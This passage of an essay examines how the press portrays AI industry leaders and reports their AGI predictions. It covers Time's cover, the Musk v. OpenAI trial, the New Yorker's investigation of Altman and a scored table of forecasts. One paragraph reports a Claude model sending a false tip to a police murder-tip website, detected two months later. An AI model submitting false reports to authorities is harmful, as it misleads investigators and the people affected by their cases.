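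The same article hints at a portrait of Anthropic as the responsible company. It describes Anthropic as the lab that "styles itself as the most safety-conscious", which attributes the judgement to Anthropic itself. Other organisations have held this role before, and a company can look responsible simply because its rival looks worse. OpenAI's founders originally presented it as an alternative to Google DeepMind, because they feared that one giant company would monopolise the technology. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) reported that by May 2026, OpenAI and its estranged co-founder Elon Musk both seemed to be surrendering the "moral high ground" that had once set the company apart.

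Time also presents AI as a race, both between companies and with China. It reports that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that was said to rival American ones. The two people it quotes or describes most fully on this are Sriram Krishnan, a Trump adviser who used to work for an investment firm, and Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan. Both wanted the United States to move faster. Presenting AI as a race suggests a remedy, in this case cutting regulation. A race also needs a finishing line, which a predicted date for AGI provides. Time does include dissent, such as Senator Josh Hawley's question of whether it was "worth killing our own children to get a leg up on China".

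Time's Person of the Year article is too critical to be called a tribute. It covers data-centre emissions and the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after forming a deep bond with ChatGPT. It also discloses that OpenAI has a licensing deal with Time, and that Salesforce, run by Time's owner, has invested in Anthropic. DW points out that the title is not an endorsement, since Hitler and Stalin have also received it.

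The cover is more flattering. It reworks a famous 1930s photograph of construction workers eating lunch on a steel beam, replacing the workers with eight technology leaders. Five of them were billionaires with a combined $870 billion, according to PBS's *Architects of AI named Time magazine's 2025 Person of the Year*. Time's editor, Sam Jacobs, said 2025 had made it clear "there will be no turning back or opting out", according to Axios' *AI architects are Time magazine's 2025 "Person of the Year"* (2025). Jacobs also wrote that "humanity will determine AI's path forward", which is hard to reconcile with the first statement if opting out is one of the paths.

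Coverage of the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic can also rely on pictures. In April 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue chief had accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue projections. The article's photograph showed Altman and Dario Amodei "not holding hands" in New Delhi almost eight weeks earlier. The photograph suggests that the story is about two men who dislike each other, although the dispute was about revenue, which investors can check.

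### Altman's five days out of office

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days. *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) studies LinkedIn and X posts about these events using controversy mapping, a method for studying public disputes about science and technology. The researcher picks a moment when people openly argue about things that usually seem settled, and records who takes part, what they connect and which problems they raise.

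Stanusch and Rogers searched LinkedIn for Altman's name and collected about 1,900 posts. For X, they used Google to find 101 organisations concerned with AI, then gathered about 1,700 posts from people who worked there, often chief executives or managers. Only about 280 of those posts mentioned Altman or OpenAI. They used software to group LinkedIn hashtags that appeared together and X accounts that reposted one another, then read prominent posts from the main groups and looked for shared visions of AI's future.

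They found three such visions. The first is "techno-hagiography", which celebrates tech leaders as if they were saints. LinkedIn users described Altman as a lone genius, a role model and a hero returning in triumph. The researchers paraphrased one post as calling him a "Tech Hercules".

Another is "regulatory ambivalence". Users agreed that AI needed rules but doubted that governments understood it well enough to write them. They thought the tech community should govern itself better.

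The researchers call the remaining vision "longtermism". It covers posts about an AGI that will surpass humans and threaten them with extinction unless it shares their values. Some users wondered whether a rumoured OpenAI algorithm called Q was already such an AGI. The label is imprecise, because longtermism usually means the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, and someone can expect a dangerous AGI in three years without holding that view.

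Stanusch and Rogers argue that these visions deflect criticism in two ways. People either talk about the future as if it had already arrived, which makes today's harms look minor, or admit a problem but present the industry as best placed to solve it. X users resisted these visions more, with some demanding urgent government regulation and others criticising the dominance of white men in tech management. Stanusch and Rogers found no noticeable discussion of AI's effects on jobs or the climate on either platform.

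All of this evidence shows how people in and around the industry talk, and none of it comes from newspapers. People use LinkedIn to advertise themselves to employers, so praise for a famous chief executive is unsurprising there.

Nobody seems to have measured how far newspapers echoed it. Bode, in *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*, claims that most reporters who depend on access to executives treated the board members as cranks. The main example is Kara Swisher, a prominent technology journalist, who wrote that "a clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery". Swisher did take the same side as many LinkedIn users, but one journalist's comment says little about the press as a whole. (Bode's piece is a polemic, and its name for the wider habit is "CEO said a thing!" journalism.)

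The larger studies don't settle the question either. The Brazilian articles that Hernandes and Corsi studied cover the right weeks, but the figure for Altman shows only how often his name appeared. The three-newspaper study summarised by the University of Manchester ends in September 2023, two months too early.

### Anonymous men and women with biographies

Two of the eight leaders on Time's cover are women, Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. In *Gendered AI*, Carstensen and Ganz (2023) studied how German journalists wrote about gender in AI. They searched six newspapers and magazines from 2015 to 2021 for articles on AI, work and gender, and kept 178 of the 3,585 results. They coded the themes of all 178, then closely read 20 that discussed several of the main themes.

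The journalists portrayed AI as a man's world, but the typical man in their articles was an anonymous young white programmer, not a company leader. Der Spiegel called the prototypical developer "white, Western, male, young" and thought it fatal that he transfers his own worldview to the technology. Thirty-two articles mentioned that developers are too alike.

Women often appeared as named experts. Journalists described a woman's origins, education, career and special talents, but usually gave only a man's job and employer. The longer introductions are flattering, but they may also suggest that a woman's expertise, unlike a man's, needs explaining.

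Carstensen and Ganz think it is naive to blame programmers so much for biased AI, because boards, customers, outsourced workers and regulators also shape what companies build. The German articles mostly left out company leaders, who are almost the only people shown on Time's cover.

This sample includes only articles that discuss gender, so it can't show how ordinary business news portrays chief executives. It also ends eleven months before ChatGPT's release. A later German study, *Diversity in Media Coverage and the Social Consequences of Artificial Intelligence*, examined about 600 articles from the year after that release. It again found a strong focus on gender and race discrimination, and little coverage of other inequalities.

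### Musk against OpenAI

In spring 2026 Musk and Altman, two of the men on Time's cover, faced each other in court. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves by betraying the organisation's founding mission. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to hold it back while he built up his own company, xAI. According to PBS's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk Sam Altman Trial*, the jury took only a couple of hours to reject the $150 billion claim, which Musk had filed too late.

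*Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites* (Roth, 2026), an opinion article for Truthout, drew its examples from 104 articles in major American dailies about the case. Reporters regularly called the two men "titans" and the case a "blockbuster", and wrote about personalities and courtroom clothes. The New York Times wrote that the trial mattered partly because it showed how two men worth a combined $670 billion behave "under extreme pressure". When the trial ended, the Times called the judgment "a major blow to Mr. Musk's credibility". The ruling was about a filing deadline, though testimony may well have damaged his credibility.

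Roth complains that this coverage turned the public into bystanders. Reporters often wrote that the case would shape the future of AI, but rarely asked whose future, or how AI was shifting power in fields such as health care, law enforcement and education. Roth prefers journalism professor Jay Rosen's advice that reporters cover "not the odds, but the stakes".

The quotations are real and the complaint is plausible, but Roth doesn't say how many of the 104 articles used this language or how they were coded. A trial is also a contest by design, and on the first day the judge told Musk's lawyers that this one was not about the safety risks of AI. Newspapers may have covered those risks during the same weeks in articles that a search for the lawsuit would miss.

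Elsewhere, several journalists drew broader lessons:

- The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a story on the "flaws and outsize ambitions" of the few billionaires who steer AI.
- Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) used the court documents. In 2017 OpenAI executives worried that Musk "could become a dictator", and in 2023 Altman pleaded by text message to attend board meetings.
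- O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, asked about the system that produced both men. The Associated Press published the article two weeks before Roth's appeared.
- Fortune complained in a headline that the case had produced "more heat than light" on who controls advanced AI.

Some of the coverage was trivial. KQED's *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics* has a reading list that includes a Wired article on the cushions people brought to court. The same list includes a Verge article with the claim in its headline that AI "is led by the wrong people".

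That headline is harsh, but it still focuses on the leaders and implies that the remedy is better leaders. The New Republic's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side* rejects this approach, citing the author Karen Hao's argument that feuds among tech elites distract from local fights, such as those over new data centres.

### Investigations

A few weeks before the trial, The New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It is 16,000 words long, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast episode about the article. Bode says it draws on about 100 of Altman's associates. One unnamed board member called Altman "unconstrained by truth", and several engineers recalled him confusing basic technical terms.

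The reporters also obtained memos that OpenAI employees had compiled, and describe the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) names Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei among the employees. Both later left to found their own AI companies, so they too are interested parties, since a rival gains when customers and investors lose faith in Altman. But they compiled the memos while they were still his colleagues, which makes the memos better evidence than anything they might say about him now.

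Time's reporters also spoke to people outside the industry, including grieving families, but the portrait of Huang depends on what he chose to show them. The New Yorker's reporters had access to written records from people who had worked under Altman. Those records give readers a good reason to want his predictions checked, though they don't show that the predictions are wrong. In its headline, the New Yorker also accepted the grandest claim about Altman, that he may control everyone's future. Some readers may have finished the article trusting him less and thinking OpenAI even more powerful.

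Much smaller stories can also hold a company to account. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A story like this gives readers a specific failure, a date and a critic with nothing to gain from AI, which they can weigh against Anthropic's reputation as the careful company. However, Anthropic itself had disclosed the incident, so reporters were still following a company announcement.

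### More critical, or only more varied

The evidence suggests that press portraits of AI's leaders have become more varied. There is less support for the stronger claim that the press has turned against them, even after the spring of 2026. Criticism was not new by then. Magalhães and Smit found plenty of conflict and unease in newspapers before the autumn of 2023, and Barakat found both heroes and villains in The New York Times in early 2024.

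Admiring and access-based coverage has also continued, sometimes in the same publication. Fortune's archive page on Sam Altman runs to 41 pages of stories. One headline from April 2026 included both Altman's call for a "New Deal" on superintelligence and critics' view that OpenAI's policy ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". On 12 September, Fortune published its editor-in-chief's exclusive interview with Altman for the podcast "Titans and Disruptors of Industry". At least two more stories that day reported Altman's statements, including his statement that a deal between the United States and China on AI would win their leaders the Nobel Peace Prize.

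Readers can also notice more criticism even as the critical share of coverage falls. For example, if newspapers published 1,000 stories about AI leaders in 2023 and 3,000 in 2026, and the critical share fell from 20% to 15%, the number of critical stories would still have risen from 200 to 450.

To tell the difference, researchers would need to code how the same outlets portrayed named leaders in each year since 2023, and no such study seems to exist. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Only about eight of them (3.2%) analysed news media, and AGI was almost absent as a topic. The review searched for research on attitudes, so it would have missed many studies of journalism, but its results suggest that researchers rarely study public attitudes and news coverage together.

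Even if critical coverage did increase in 2026, reporters may not have changed their approach. The lawsuit made private emails and texts public and put executives on the witness stand, which gave journalists damaging material for very little effort. Gandy's information subsidy usually helps the company that supplies it, but here two wealthy opponents were each supplying material against the other. Bennett's indexing theory also predicts more criticism when powerful people disagree in public. If either explanation is right, coverage should become less critical once the dispute ends. Fortune's September stories about Altman fit that prediction, but its October story about Claude doesn't.

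## Case records of AGI predictions and how the press reported them

Most of the studies described so far measure coverage in aggregate. Following a single prediction from the speaker's words to the deadline can show where a "may" turned into a "will", which checks a reporter skipped, and whether anyone revisited the prediction when the date arrived. The checks in the table are the usual ones: a definition, the speaker's stake, the speaker's record and an independent source.

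| Speaker | Date | Wording | Deadline | Checks in coverage | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Aug 2023 | After an hour's talk, "basically like a generally well-educated human" | Aug 2025 to Aug 2026 | No challenge from the interviewer | Same interviewer, 2026 | Probably a hit, on a loose test |
| Musk | Apr 2024 | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Varied widely by outlet | A critic's bet, unanswered | Miss |
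| Altman | Jan 2025 | "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" | None | Definitions, present limits | Altman later named the end of 2026 | Impossible to score |
| Amodei | Mar 2025 | "three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Sept 2025 | A rival forecast | Trade press and researchers | Missed date, right direction |
| Krishna (IBM) | Mar 2025 | "20-30% of the code could get written by AI" | None | Reporter set it against Amodei's | None found | Fitted the industry for a year, then too low |
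| Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go (paraphrase) | May 2030 at the latest | Interviewer dropped the time limit | Not due | Open |
| OpenAI | Oct 2025 | "automated AI research intern" | Sept 2026 | Not coded | OpenAI's progress reports | Met, on a loose standard |
| Musk | Aug 2026 | "anything digital … at a superhuman level by the end of next year" | End of 2027 | Scope, record in general terms | Wider claim weeks later | Open |
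| Hassabis | Oct 2026 | AGI within two to three years (paraphrase) | Oct 2028 to Oct 2029 | Definition, record | Not due | Open |
| Legg | Nov 2026 | 65% for "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (paraphrase) | End of 2027 | Not coded | Not due | Open |

### Musk and the end of 2025

On 8 April 2024, Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, interviewed Elon Musk in a livestream on X. Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. The critic Gary Marcus published the full passage the next day in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. But when Tangen asked about AGI, Musk said "probably next year, within two years", which extends the deadline to April 2026, so reporters could take either date from the same interview.

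Reuters used the second answer, and the American broadcaster KSL ran the wire report under the headline *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human*. The report does poorly on the checks. It includes Musk's definition of AGI as "smarter than the smartest human", so readers know roughly what he meant, but not how to measure it. The reporters mention that Musk founded xAI to challenge OpenAI, but not what he might gain from the prediction. They give none of his earlier forecasts and quote no independent source. The only other person whose remarks they report is Tangen, whose fund was one of Tesla's largest shareholders.

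In Fortune, Morris (2024) covered the same interview in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, drawing on the Financial Times' account. Unlike Reuters, Morris checked Musk's record and his financial stake in the prediction. Morris warned that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell, and cited self-driving Teslas, a flight to Mars by 2024 and the Cybertruck, which came out more than two years late. Morris also reported that xAI was seeking billions from investors at a valuation of $18 billion, and that Musk had previously expected full AGI in 2029. All of this was already public, so a reporter could check it without calling anyone.

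Musk said that the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. Marcus asked what sentient compute was. Morris wrote that AI would by then be smarter than every human on earth, which is easier to understand but may not be what Musk meant. Morris didn't define "smarter" or quote an outside expert.

A third report, Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024), criticized the definition of AGI. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies machine learning, objected to treating AI systems as similar to humans. The reporter alluded to Musk's record by writing that he had made his prediction "again", and contrasted the prediction with the view of Meta's Yann LeCun that human-level AI was still far off. LeCun also worked for a company with a stake in AI, so Kording was the more independent source.

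BusinessLIVE (2024) ran the Reuters report in South Africa, and Otago Daily Times' *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year* carried it in New Zealand. NDTV's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Be Smarter Than The Smartest Human* (2024), published in India, changed little beyond the headline. If a wire report leaves out the speaker's record, every unchanged reprint leaves it out too. Four of these six articles omit the record, but all four are versions of the Reuters report, so only one of the three original reports omits it.

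Marcus offered Musk a $1 million bet against the prediction, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Days later Marcus wrote that The Wall Street Journal had asked Musk's staff about the bet and received no reply.

Musk's prediction of AI "smarter than any one human" failed. The phrase is vague, but in December 2025 Shane Legg was still listing ordinary mental abilities that AI systems lacked, and Musk's later forecasts place comparable abilities in the future. In July 2026 the British magazine Business Matters reported one of these forecasts under the headline *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026), but the article's search summary has "may surpass".

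### The forecast for the end of 2027

On 31 August 2026, Musk wrote on X that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level, excluding work that requires "shaping atoms". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the old prediction with its date quietly postponed from 2025. That is a little unfair, because the predicted event has also changed. The new claim leaves out physical work, and people can test it because it describes what AI will do rather than how smart it will be. It is also very demanding, since a single digital task at which a skilled person still beats every AI system would refute it.

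Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) covered the post the same day in India. The reporter explained that the prediction excluded physical work, noted Musk's earlier "aggressive" AI forecasts, and warned that this one was only his own assessment. The report was better than Reuters's 2024 report, but it gave no example of a predicted date that Musk had missed, did not mention his AI business, and quoted no expert.

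The article also reports, based on a summary "circulating on X", that Musk named coding, legal work, accounting and several other fields, but the post that Marcus reproduces names none of them. The article also changes "anything" at a superhuman level to "match or exceed" human ability in "nearly every category", which shows that a paraphrase can weaken a prediction as well as strengthen it.

About three weeks later, the same outlet reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) that Musk now expected AI to outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. This claim was broader than the earlier one, and its date was looser. Anyone checking Musk's record in 2029 will have to choose which forecast to use.

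In another recent example from Marcus, the technology news site The Information reported Musk's predictions about humanoid robots and his motive for building them, but not how his earlier timelines had turned out.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his best-known short-term prediction at an event in Washington on 10 March 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), records that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

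That evening Amodei also said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years AI could match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that people do remotely. He gave no probability for the forecast about code.

Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, covered the speech for Fortune three days later. The article quoted Amodei's "may" correctly, but the caption under his photograph said AI "will" be writing all code in a year. Fore included Amodei's point that human programmers would stay useful for a while, and cited a government forecast that software jobs would grow by 17% between 2023 and 2033. Fore also reported a rival prediction from Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, who expected AI to write 20% to 30% of code. Both men's companies sell AI, but Fore mentioned neither man's stake nor his record of predictions.

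In *Hype, Anthropic’s Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, Marcus complained that the hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, accepted Amodei's code prediction without question. He suggested that they could have checked Anthropic's job listings, which included many openings for software engineers. An interviewer should have asked about the openings, but the answer would have done little to test the prediction, because Amodei had predicted who would write the code, not that Anthropic would stop hiring engineers.

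Several people revisited this prediction when it came due. At the six-month mark, the trade publication ITPro ran *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, which shows that sceptical headlines can also overstate what their articles say. The full headline says the forecast is "nowhere nearly" becoming a reality, while the article says more mildly that it "hasn't quite come to fruition" and points out how hard it is to measure code across many industries.

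Amodei defended the prediction in an interview with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, calling it "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether AI now wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several journalists reported only the first answer.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* a little over seven months after the speech. Using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into a shared codebase. The share would be closer to 90% if it included scripts that are run once and thrown away. Redwood concluded that the prediction had failed even on the generous reading that Amodei meant only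 Anthropic, and held Amodei, not the journalists, mainly responsible for the confusion.

Redwood also worked out how much the miss should count against him. Someone who says "three to six months" probably gives the event about a 65% chance of happening within six months, and so a 35% chance of not happening. Suppose a sceptic had given it a 20% chance. The sceptic then gave 80% to what actually happened, and the sceptic's advantage is

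log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits

Redwood put its own advantage at slightly over one bit, meaning it gave the actual outcome slightly more than twice as much probability as the other forecaster did. That is a modest penalty for the other forecaster, because things that are 65% likely fail to happen about a third of the time. Several such misses in a row would be a much worse sign.

### What happened to the code after the deadline

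The share of Anthropic's code written by Claude kept rising after most reporters had lost interest. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, put the share at "pretty much 100%" across the company. Anthropic later gave a lower official figure in *When AI builds itself*, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder reported this figure as "over 90%" in its headline and "more than 80 percent" in its text.

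The wider software industry was well behind. DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, regularly asks developers how much of their merged code AI wrote without major human changes. The share was 22% in its report for the end of 2025 (DX, 2025) and 27.4% in its report for the first quarter of 2026. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, which used data from more than 400 companies, described a steep increase in the second quarter. Even twice the first-quarter share would be only about 55%.

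Whether Amodei was wrong depends on what he meant by "the code". His forecast was wrong by a wide margin for the whole industry but perhaps a year late for Anthropic, which is fairly close given that AI's share of the code started in the low single digits. A reporter could have settled much of this in March 2025 by asking whose code he meant and how to count it.

Amodei later made a similar forecast at Davos in January 2026, where, according to Fortune, he predicted that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most of the work of software engineers. The end of that range is January 2027.

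### Sceptical forecasts that events overtook

Krishna's forecast is hard to judge because it had no deadline. For about a year it described the industry well, since DX's figures of 22% and 27.4% are almost exactly what he predicted. But the share at Anthropic had passed 30% by the autumn of 2025, and the industry's had probably done so by mid-2026. If Krishna meant the number as a lasting limit, he was wrong. Fortune reported his cautious forecast beside Amodei's bold one in March 2025, and neither came with enough detail to be scored fairly.

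Marcus had also called Amodei's claims about code "outright fanciful". He was right that they wouldn't come true within six months, but "fanciful" suggests they were many years away, and at Anthropic they had mostly come true after fourteen months.

A forecast by Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent AI critic, did worse. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. The software engineer Dan Luu compared these claims with the companies' accounts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Google's and Microsoft's revenue also grew in both periods.

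Zitron also said in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year, and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu notes that people tend to cite Zitron as someone who has looked at the numbers. A reporter who quotes a sceptic for balance should therefore check that person's record as carefully as a chief executive's. Sceptics can also have a stake, if their audience wants a particular answer.

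### Predictions that are hard to score

In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He thought a model that seems "basically like a generally well-educated human" in an hour's conversation could arrive in two or three years, unless safety concerns slowed development. Marcus later described this as a prediction that AGI would come in two to three years, which is a much stronger claim.

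Marcus also accused Amodei of letting the date slip, but he was writing in March 2025, five months before even the shorter of the two periods had ended. The prediction probably came true by the test Amodei described. Chatbots in 2026 can hold an educated conversation for an hour, though they still make some mistakes that no educated person would. Marcus is right that Patel didn't challenge the answer at the time. When Patel interviewed Amodei again in 2026, Amodei said progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", which is a wide margin for a forecast of two or three years.

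Altman's January 2025 statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI is even harder to assess. Nobody outside the company could check what he knew, and the statement would be compatible with AGI being built in 2026 or 2040. The next month, Axios added useful context by citing a New York Times report that Altman had told Donald Trump the industry would deliver AGI during the new presidential term, which ends in January 2029. The article also explained that companies define AGI differently, and listed tasks that AI systems still got wrong, such as counting the repeated letters in a long word.

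These checks are useful, but a list of current faults is the weakest. Developers may fix every fault long before the predicted date, and readers still won't know whether the prediction was reasonable. It was more useful to remind readers that when ChatGPT came out, technology leaders had promised great advances within a few years, and that they were now promising them again.

Altman has since given a date, the end of 2026. In an interview with Alex Heath that Time published around the start of September, he also said that a year earlier he had not expected OpenAI to be on a short path to superintelligence. Marcus thinks Heath should have reminded Altman that in August 2025 he was comparing GPT-5 to someone with a PhD. But Altman's account of his past views is roughly accurate, because a system with the knowledge of a PhD isn't a superintelligence, and in 2024 he had put superintelligence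 "a few thousand days" away.

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Two months later Alex Kantrowitz, the host of the Big Technology Podcast, recapped this to Amodei as the claim that AI could wipe out half of these jobs, according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). Kantrowitz kept the word "could" but left out the time limit, so a listener couldn't tell whether Amodei was talking about next year or the distant future. The five years end in May 2030, and even then researchers would have to separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to other causes.

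OpenAI's goal of an "automated AI research intern" had a clear date, but it was unclear what would count as meeting it. Altman announced the goal in October 2025, with a deadline of September 2026, and said the company might fail. That September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal and was now aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a later OpenAI post, gives the best evidence of what the intern can do. In October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users. These results would be a success to someone who expects an intern to need supervision, but not to someone who expects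 an intern to finish most half-day tasks alone. Reporters who want to judge the 2028 goal should ask OpenAI now which tasks a "researcher" will have to complete, and how often.

### Company dates and expert forecasts

Reporters can also compare a company's date with forecasts by people who don't work there. AFP's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, from March 2025, did this for predictions by Altman and Amodei. It reported that many researchers saw such claims as marketing, and that companies had investments that needed to pay off. It also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which researchers doubted the approach of scaling up current methods. Marcus notes that more than 84% of those surveyed thought neural networks alone would not be enough.

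Those answers are about methods, not dates. Legg also thinks AGI needs some new algorithms, but he still gave it an even chance of arriving by 2028.

The most useful comparison for predicted dates is a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* covered the results in late 2025. The institute asked computer scientists, economists, people in the industry and AI researchers, some of whom were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. On average, they gave a 23% chance to "rapid progress" by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and independently finds new cures for cancer.

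The panel's forecast contradicts some of the companies' predictions more than others. Amodei's forecast of AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 resembles the panel's scenario but comes at least three years sooner, so the two disagree. Legg's minimal AGI only has to match what people can typically do, so an expert could easily give it a 65% chance before 2028 and the panel's scenario a 23% chance by 2030.

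Gizmodo's article misses this difference because it treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Its headline also makes the experts sound more dismissive than they were, since 23% is a substantial chance of changes that large within about five years.

The article does report how experts' earlier predictions turned out, which reporters rarely check. In a 2022 study by the same institute, AI experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system did it in July 2025, so the experts' prediction was about five years too late and the superforecasters' about ten. Independent forecasters don't have a company's reasons to exaggerate, but they can still be badly wrong. The panel also answered before AI's mathematical results of 2026, and the same people might well give higher probabilities today.

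Two forecasts from Google DeepMind are still open. Hassabis's two-to-three-year forecast runs to October 2029 at the latest. The news site Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. "Before 2028" excludes 2028 itself, which his earlier "by 2028" left unclear.

### Why famous cases can't give a rate

The cases in the table can't be used to estimate what fraction of predictions the press repeats uncritically, mainly because such cases become known through critics, who write about the reports that annoy them. Critics have little reason to write about a short item that defined its terms and quoted a sceptic.

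Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 reports of timeline claims in a year, and 300 of them repeat the claim uncritically. A critic collects 40 examples, 36 of them from those 300. Anyone who relies on this collection will conclude that 90% of reports are uncritical, when the true rate is 30%. The predictions in such a collection are also unrepresentative, because bold forecasts by famous people get the most attention and probably fail more often than dull ones.

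A small random sample would avoid this bias but still say very little. If three of eight randomly chosen reports lacked every check, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 9% to 76%. To get within five points either way, a researcher would need roughly

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385 reports

and more than that if many of them are copies of the same wire story.

Single cases can show that something can happen, but not how often it does. The three reports on Musk show that Morris took a few sentences to check a speaker's record. The reports on Amodei show that a caption can omit a qualification that appears in the text.

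### When a date slips

A missed deadline is much stronger evidence that a forecast's date was wrong than that the predicted change won't happen. When Amodei's six months ran out, a reader could fairly have concluded that he was too optimistic, but one who concluded that AI wasn't going to write most of Anthropic's code would have been wrong within a year. The date still matters because people may act on it. A student who gave up on programming in March 2025 because of the six-month deadline, or an investor who bought shares because of it, relied on the part of the forecast that failed.

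One way to tell whether a forecast is just late or keeps receding is to compare how far its deadline moves with how much time has passed. In April 2024, Musk's deadline was almost 21 months away. In August 2026, his new one was 16 months away. The deadline had moved by 24 months in nearly 29, so if the two predictions describe roughly the same event, it was less than five months closer.

Hassabis has not moved his dates later in this way. Axios reported in January 2025 that he thought AGI was "probably a handful of years away", which fits his latest forecast.

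A receding date doesn't prove bad faith, however. Suppose someone sincerely believes that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives within two years is then

1 − 0.7² = 51%

so "about two years" is a fair summary. If two years pass without AGI and nothing has changed the forecaster's mind, the honest answer is still "about two years". From the outside this looks exactly like a chief executive who moves the date whenever it gets close. A reporter can tell them apart only by asking for a probability each time and keeping the answers.

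## Press critics on whether reporters are too trusting or too dismissive

Press critics' examples can show what a reporter did in one case and what a better one might have done, but not how often reporters go wrong. The critics disagree sharply about what reporters are doing wrong. Some complain that reporters repeat whatever executives tell them about AGI. Others complain that most reporters dismiss the subject and are missing the most important story of their careers.

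### "CEO said a thing!"

The journalist Karl Bode, in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, an essay from March 2026, attacks articles that pass on an executive's claim with no context or challenge. Bode's four mock rules for writing one are that the reporter must never challenge the claim, mention the speaker's earlier claims, quote an independent expert, or check later whether the claim came true. The forbidden steps are close to the usual checks on a timeline claim, although Bode doesn't mention definitions. One of the essay's examples shows why definitions matter, because TechRadar has Altman predicting "Artificial Superintelligence (AGI)", as if the two were the same.

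Bode's evidence is roughly ten headlines, mostly about Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. Headlines are a poor guide to whether a reporter followed the rules. Bode names Fortune as one of the worst offenders, but a Fortune article by Morris breaks at least two of the four rules. It weighs Musk's 2024 forecast against his record and his need for investors' money, although its headline, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, would fit Bode's list.

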